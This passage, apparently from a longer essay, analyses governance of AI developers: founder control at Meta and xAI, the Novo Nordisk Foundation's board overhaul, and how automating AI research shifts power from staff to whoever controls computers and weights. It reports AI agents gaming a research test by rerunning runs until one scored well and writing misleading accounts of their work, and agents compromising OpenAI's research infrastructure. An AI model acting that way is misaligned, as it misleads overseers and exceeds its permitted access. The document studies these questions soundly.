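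Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani made the best-known case for founder control in "Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision" (2016). An entrepreneur may believe in a plan whose value she can't prove to investors, because the evidence doesn't exist yet or because they see it differently. If they can replace her halfway through, she may never finish it. Control lets her carry on, and if she is right, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares. Goshen and Hamdani point to Henry Ford, who fell out with the investors in his first two car companies before he succeeded with a third. They distinguish the shared gain from private gains a controller takes at other shareholders' expense, which they think the law should prevent.

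In "The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock" (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept that founder control may be worth having at first. They argue that it becomes less valuable as the founder ages and the industry changes, and more costly as the founder sells shares. Investors also cannot count on founders to give up control once it does more harm than good. If equal voting raised Meta's value by $50 billion, Mark Zuckerberg would gain $6.7 billion from his 13.4 percent stake but lose his control, which he might well value more. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that dual-class structures expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders unconnected to the controller vote to extend them.

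Meta listed in May 2012, so a ten-year limit would have forced a vote in 2022. That year its shares lost almost two-thirds of their value while Zuckerberg spent heavily on virtual reality, and investors might well have taken away his control. The shares ended the year at about $120 and were valued at $580.60 in the 2026 deal. Goshen and Hamdani could fairly cite this as a case of investors losing patience too soon, although much of the recovery came from advertising and from cost cuts that some of those investors had demanded. Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses, accounted for 18 percent of Meta's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion, and has yet to make a profit.

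Broader evidence favors a time limit. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that American companies with dual-class shares tended to be valued more highly than comparable companies when they listed, but that the advantage faded as they got older. Shareholders can't tell from an average whether a particular founder's plan is about to pay off, so Bebchuk and Kastiel would let them vote on it.

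This debate is about shareholders' money. A founder with secure control could hold back a dangerous model that investors wanted released, or release one that everyone else at the company wanted to hold back. Because the founder has the votes to do either, the public has to rely on the founder's judgment or on the law.

### xAI after its founding

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form similar to the one Anthropic uses. By May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission, xAI had dropped this status. The press did not notice until August 2025, when CNBC reported the change from state records.

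Unlike OpenAI, xAI had never held charitable assets that attorneys general could protect, so its owners could abandon its public benefit purpose on their own. A benefit corporation's mission therefore depends on its shareholders' support, unless the charter gives someone else a veto.

By February 2026, six of the 11 people who founded xAI with Musk had left, including Igor Babuschkin, who started a fund that supports AI safety research, and Jimmy Ba and Tony Wu, who announced their departures within about a day of each other. More left that spring. Musk said that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it.

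Musk could do this because the other founders did not leave as a group and had no way to stop him. xAI also had large computing clusters and Musk's ability to raise money, which the departing founders could not take with them. Nolan reports that in August 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked xAI's best model above Google's. xAI had remained competitive after losing most of its founding researchers, though it might have done better with them.

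Meta's researchers have had no more success opposing its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. In 2025 he reorganized the company's AI work around a new group led by Alexandr Wang, whom he had recruited from Scale AI. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's AI research lab and openly doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, left at the end of the year to start his own company.

### How a foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board

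Novo Nordisk makes the obesity drug Wegovy and the diabetes drug Ozempic. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity, owns about 28 percent of the company's shares and has 77 percent of the votes. Its position resembles the OpenAI Foundation's.

By 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the United States to its rival Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen by more than half from their 2024 peak. In May the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The chair of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Lars Rebien Sørensen, began attending board meetings as an observer. The directors then proposed adding some new members and keeping some current ones for continuity, but the foundation wanted more extensive change. On October 21, the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and the other six independent directors would step down. Shareholders elected Sørensen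 as chair on November 14.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's votes made the result certain, but OpenAI's directors also had an undisputed right to act in 2023. The foundation was also in a position to use its right. It had large investments outside the company as well as dividends from it, and Novo Nordisk was still very profitable, so no investor could make new funding conditional on keeping the old board. Sørensen, Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, could judge the directors' explanations for himself and was available to replace their chair.

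Novo Nordisk's most valuable assets, including its patents, factories and regulatory approvals, also belong to the company, so a scientist who leaves for a competitor can't start selling Wegovy there. The directors who left had no large group of employees ready to follow them. Staff had little reason to defend the old leadership, since the company had announced 9,000 job cuts in September.

The foundation and its critics disagreed about how to run a business, and the foundation had a great deal of money at stake. It did not have to give up profit for its mission, as an AI company's guardian body might. Its victory also does not show that it was right. In February 2026, under the new board, Novo Nordisk forecast that its sales would fall that year, and its shares dropped by about 17 percent in a day.

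Research on other foundation-owned companies raises a further doubt. Most of it comes from Denmark, partly because American tax law has generally barred private foundations from owning more than 20 percent of a business since 1969. In "The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms" (2021), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen asked how such companies can do well when a foundation's directors choose their own successors and have no personal stake. They measured "managerial distance", or how separate a foundation's leadership is from the company's, including how much their boards overlap. Companies with more distance performed better. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance leads a foundation's directors to judge the company as an owner would, instead of defending decisions they helped to make.

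Better-run companies may simply be more likely to keep the two boards apart, so the finding doesn't prove that distance improves performance. If distance does improve performance, the foundation's victory in the dispute may make its oversight worse, because Sørensen now chairs both boards, as Bret Taylor does at OpenAI.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Owner's or board's votes | Funding that opponents couldn't cut off | What could walk out | Available successor | Staff support | Who prevailed |
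|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Full right to dismiss | None; relied on Microsoft and other investors | Nearly all the researchers, with computers waiting for them | Two interim chiefs in three days | Almost all backed Altman | The chief executive |
| Google and DeepMind, to 2021 | All | Ample | Researchers, but not code or computers | Not needed, as Google was not replacing anyone | Never publicly tested | The owner |
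| Zuckerberg at Meta, 2026 | 60.6% | Large revenue, though cash had become tight | Individual researchers | None named for him | No collective challenge | The founder, with some concessions |
| Musk at xAI | Control; about 82% of SpaceX, its new parent | Musk's investors, then SpaceX | Co-founders, who left at different times | Musk stayed in charge | No collective challenge | The founder |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025 | 77% | Its own investments and the company's profits | Very little of the company's value | A former chief executive | No revolt | The foundation |

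OpenAI differed from the other cases because Altman and the staff could have rebuilt much of the company elsewhere, which the owners' opponents in the other cases could not do. Voting power doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI's directors had all the legal power they needed. Votes weren't decisive at WeWork either, where the founder lost despite holding them and lacked the cash.

These explanations are hard to separate with five cases. OpenAI's board lacked independent funding, a committed successor and staff support, so the lack of any one of them might have been decisive.

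The cases are also famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often owners lose. Suppose owners and managers have 100 serious disputes and the owners win 90. Most of those victories attract little attention, because an executive resigns "to pursue other interests" or drops a plan after a difficult phone call. If the press reports five of the owners' victories and all ten of their defeats, owners will seem to lose two disputes out of three. The famous cases also leave out disputes that never start, such as when a board doesn't try to dismiss anyone because it expects a walkout.

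Studying all companies with a given structure avoids some of this bias. "Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners" (Thomsen and three colleagues, 2018) did this for Denmark's foundation-owned companies and found that they borrowed less than others, survived longer and replaced their managers less often. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's intervention was therefore unusual even among similar foundations. The low rate of replacement may reflect patience with good managers, or many foundations may leave poor ones in place.

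## How automated AI research changes who is indispensable

OpenAI's directors lost their 2023 dispute with Sam Altman largely because nearly all of the company's researchers could leave together. AI systems now do part of those researchers' work. If AI comes to do most of it, a developer could survive a walkout. Power would then depend less on the loyalty of staff and more on control of the computers, the model weights and the permissions to use them.

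### The bargaining example with automation

In the earlier bargaining example, a company earned 100 with its research team and 40 without it, the team could earn 30 elsewhere, and an equal split of the surplus gave the team 45. Suppose AI now lets the company earn 85 without the team, and rivals have automated too, so the team could earn only 10 elsewhere. The two sides would earn a total of 95 if they separated, so staying together creates a surplus of 5. Splitting it equally gives the team 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 and the company 85 + 2.5 = 87.5.

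The team's pay has fallen by 32.5, of which 22.5 comes from the company's better fallback and 10 from the team's worse one. A walkout would also hurt the company less. Before automation, it would have left the company with 40 instead of 55, a loss of 15. Now it would leave the company with 85 instead of 87.5, a loss of 2.5, which is small enough that directors could dismiss a chief executive even if the team would leave too.

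If this company were the only one to have automated, the team could still earn 30 elsewhere, and the company would still have 85 without the team. Together they would earn 100, but apart they would earn a total of 115, so the team would leave.

AI could also make a few people more valuable. Suppose the company can earn 300 when five experts direct its AI agents, but only 150 without the experts, because the agents would waste computing time on poor experiments. If the experts could earn 50 elsewhere, they get 100, or 20 each. The company keeps 200, and losing the experts would cost it 50, more than losing the whole team would have cost before automation. Five people can also agree on a joint threat much more easily than several hundred can, although it would be easier for the company to buy off one or two of them.

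Automation could also help a departing team by letting it rebuild quickly with rented computers and AI agents. If that raised what the team could earn elsewhere from 10 to 40, it would leave, because the two sides would earn more apart (125) than together. The company would lose little unless the new business took its customers. But if competition from the team would cut what the company could earn without it from 85 to 50, the team could stay and bargain its pay back up to 45, its level before automation.

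### What AI does inside the developers

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

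According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August AI agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively. A researcher who leaves gives up access to that computing.

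People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. In the six months before the report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic likewise says its staff are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust, but this advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the AI's suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. These figures show that the models improved, but they don't establish that the models have better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately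 picked moments when the human choice was poor.

The best outside evidence on the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

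### Whether agents replace staff or multiply them

A company may still need its researchers even if AI doubles its rate of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which labor and computing power matter equally to research, so that progress depends on the square root of each. Labor must then rise fourfold to double the rate of discovery. She also accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find, and estimates that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Informal reports from its staff suggest a figure of about 12.

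The same model can be used to estimate how much useful work a company would lose in a walkout. Suppose agents do three workdays for every human workday, roughly OpenAI's ratio, and an agent's workday is as useful as a person's. In one case, the agents keep working when staff leave. In the other, each agent needs a person to direct it, so the agents' useful work falls in proportion to the number of staff.

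| Share of staff who leave | Research lost if agents carry on alone | Research lost if agents need direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 29% |
| 90% | 12% | 68% |

Losing half of its computing power would reduce the company's output by 29 percent in either case. So if agents can carry on alone, a cloud supplier that withdrew half of the company's computers would do more damage than a walkout by nine-tenths of the staff.

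Developers still seem closer to the right-hand column, judging by the number of interventions at OpenAI. The company's fallback also depends on its rivals. With AI, a tenth of its staff might keep research going at the pace of 2024, but the company would still fall behind if competitors with full staffs were moving much faster.

### Tests of whole research projects

AI agents do best when someone gives them a goal they can measure. In an Anthropic experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. Claude agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 worth of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

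Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique, apparently copied from older methods, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both wrote misleading accounts of their work. Newer models that probably knew the paper did better but did not match the human method.

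In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including former OpenAI director Helen Toner, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 to spend on AI models, plus credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The study covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, but a second model made nearly all the same mistakes.

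These tests probably understate what developers can do with AI. Both used models that their makers have since surpassed, and a company can spend far more on one research question than an outside tester. In August, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported that a system from the startup Intology had beaten a human baseline at improving openly available models once it had a very large amount of computing power. This result supports the idea that a small team could rebuild with rented machines. But such a team would lack its old employer's unreleased models, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using their services to build competing models.

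Judging research, including research by AI, is the skill that remains scarce. For example, someone has to notice when a method worked only because the agent kept rerunning it. A company that lost everyone able to do this might keep producing results without knowing which to believe.

### Pay and hiring

Rival AI companies still pay a lot for senior researchers, which suggests that automation has not yet made them easy to replace. Google lost the co-leader of its Gemini work to OpenAI in June 2026, and Nvidia's deal with Poolside later that year brought it 109 of the startup's staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. That is ten times the yearly cost of its median researcher's current agent use. Pay this high could reflect the value of experts who direct AI, or a last rush for talent before automation goes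 further.

Junior staff seem more exposed. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in US payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while older developers' employment held up. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring may explain some of this, and few of these people worked at AI developers. But this is the pattern one would expect if AI replaced people who carry out tasks before those who choose them.

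Automation may also weaken the ties that let employees act together. One Anthropic employee described work as a "gift economy of small favors" that Claude was displacing, because Claude could help faster and nobody owed it anything afterward. At OpenAI, fewer researchers were coming to the sessions where other teams helped with their experiments, and one team had stopped holding these sessions. Colleagues who rarely need each other's help have fewer chances to learn that they share a worry about a model.

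### Losing refusal as a check

"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that replacing people with AI removes a check on leaders. Anyone trying to seize power has always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. A leader with AI systems that could do those jobs would not need their help. The paper argues that the danger is greatest if a few people have sole access to the strongest systems, or if those systems are loyal to particular individuals.

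The argument that AI could make it easier to overthrow a government, by reducing the number of people who must cooperate, also applies to a chief executive who wants to evade the board. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 200 employees, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of telling the directors. The chance that nobody tells them is about 2 percent. If AI reduces the number of employees needed to five, that chance rises to about 90 percent. Resignations also become less of a concern for the executive, because five people are easier to select for loyalty and easier to replace.

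However, staff refusal has not always protected the public. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their power to defeat the board meant to protect the public, and in 2026 Google's employees failed to stop a Pentagon contract. If OpenAI's board had been able to run the company without its researchers, it could have ignored their letter. Automation removes the staff's power to stop a reckless executive, but also their power to keep the board from firing one.

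Executives have ordinary commercial reasons to automate research, so doing it is not evidence that they want to escape these checks. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

### Models that refuse orders

Davidson and his coauthors proposed training AI systems not to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Anthropic adopted a similar idea in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Anthropic reasons there that power grabs have needed many people's cooperation, and it asks Claude to refuse to help, as those people might have done, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

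A model that reliably refused could be a stronger check than staff, because it has no shares or career to protect and every copy would refuse. But because the copies are alike, one flaw in training or one successful argument could make them all comply. The executives it would check also control its training, so they could retrain it or use another model. Anthropic's constitution allows for specialized models that do not fully follow it.

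Most disputes between executives and a guardian body would also involve lawful orders. Google's work on Project Maven was legal, and so is releasing a model after four weeks of tests when the safety researchers wanted ten. A model trained to refuse only unlawful or plainly illegitimate orders would help with both. Training it to refuse whenever it disagreed would let it veto the directors' decisions too, and would make the model harder for them to correct if its judgment was wrong.

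### AI help for the board

Part-time directors could use AI to compare test logs with what executives wrote in the board papers and list the discrepancies. WilmerHale's review after Altman's dismissal took months. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, its reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website.

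AI could also remove a drawback of better-informed boards. In the numerical example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, easier investigation left the board slightly worse off because the manager put in less effort. If AI agents searched for projects in her place, and searched just as hard whatever they expected the board to do, easier investigation would benefit the board.

This help is much less useful if the executives control it. They could decide which files the board's AI may read, and the company would have trained it. A director without technical staff would struggle to tell a sound AI summary from one like the write-ups in Epoch's test. Executives could also use AI to produce long, persuasive safety documents. Using a rival's model would avoid some of these problems, but few companies would send their secrets to a competitor.

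Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its investigation, to avoid helping other developers. That reason does not apply to Anthropic's own directors. It may be better for a board to hire evaluators to do the same work, with AI to help them search the records, so that directors can read the findings in full.

### Who holds the keys

The guardian body does not automatically gain any power that researchers lose. A board can order a halt to training, but someone with the right access credentials has to carry it out. At a highly automated developer, a small group of engineers might control which agents run, what they may do, and who can copy the weights. If the chief executive picks that group, she needs the loyalty of a dozen people rather than the support of more than 700 employees, as Altman did.

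In July 2008, Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, showed how much power an administrator can have by refusing to give his managers the passwords to the city's main computer network. He held out after his arrest until the mayor visited him in jail. The network kept running, but the city could not control it for nearly two weeks. A jury convicted Childs in 2010. The law treats this power differently from a researcher's, because a court can order someone to hand over a password but won't order a researcher to keep having ideas. At an AI developer, though, two weeks might be long enough to release a model or copy its weights.

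OpenAI used similar controls for safety in 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service it used to run training, and one important type of training fell sharply. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure systems. Computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59 percent in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. A guardian body that can block one model but has no authority over total computing power may therefore only redirect the work.

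A board could prevent a small group from having sole control by requiring two people to approve any large training run or transfer of weights. One of them would be an engineer whom only the guardian body could dismiss. That engineer would need to understand the requests, or the approval would become a formality. The board could also have the system send its records directly to the directors. Cloud suppliers could still shut off the computers they own, whatever the board decided.

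Researchers who want such arrangements have a reason to press for them while still hard to replace. In the example, the company would give up as much as 15 to keep its team before automation, but no more than 2.5 afterward.
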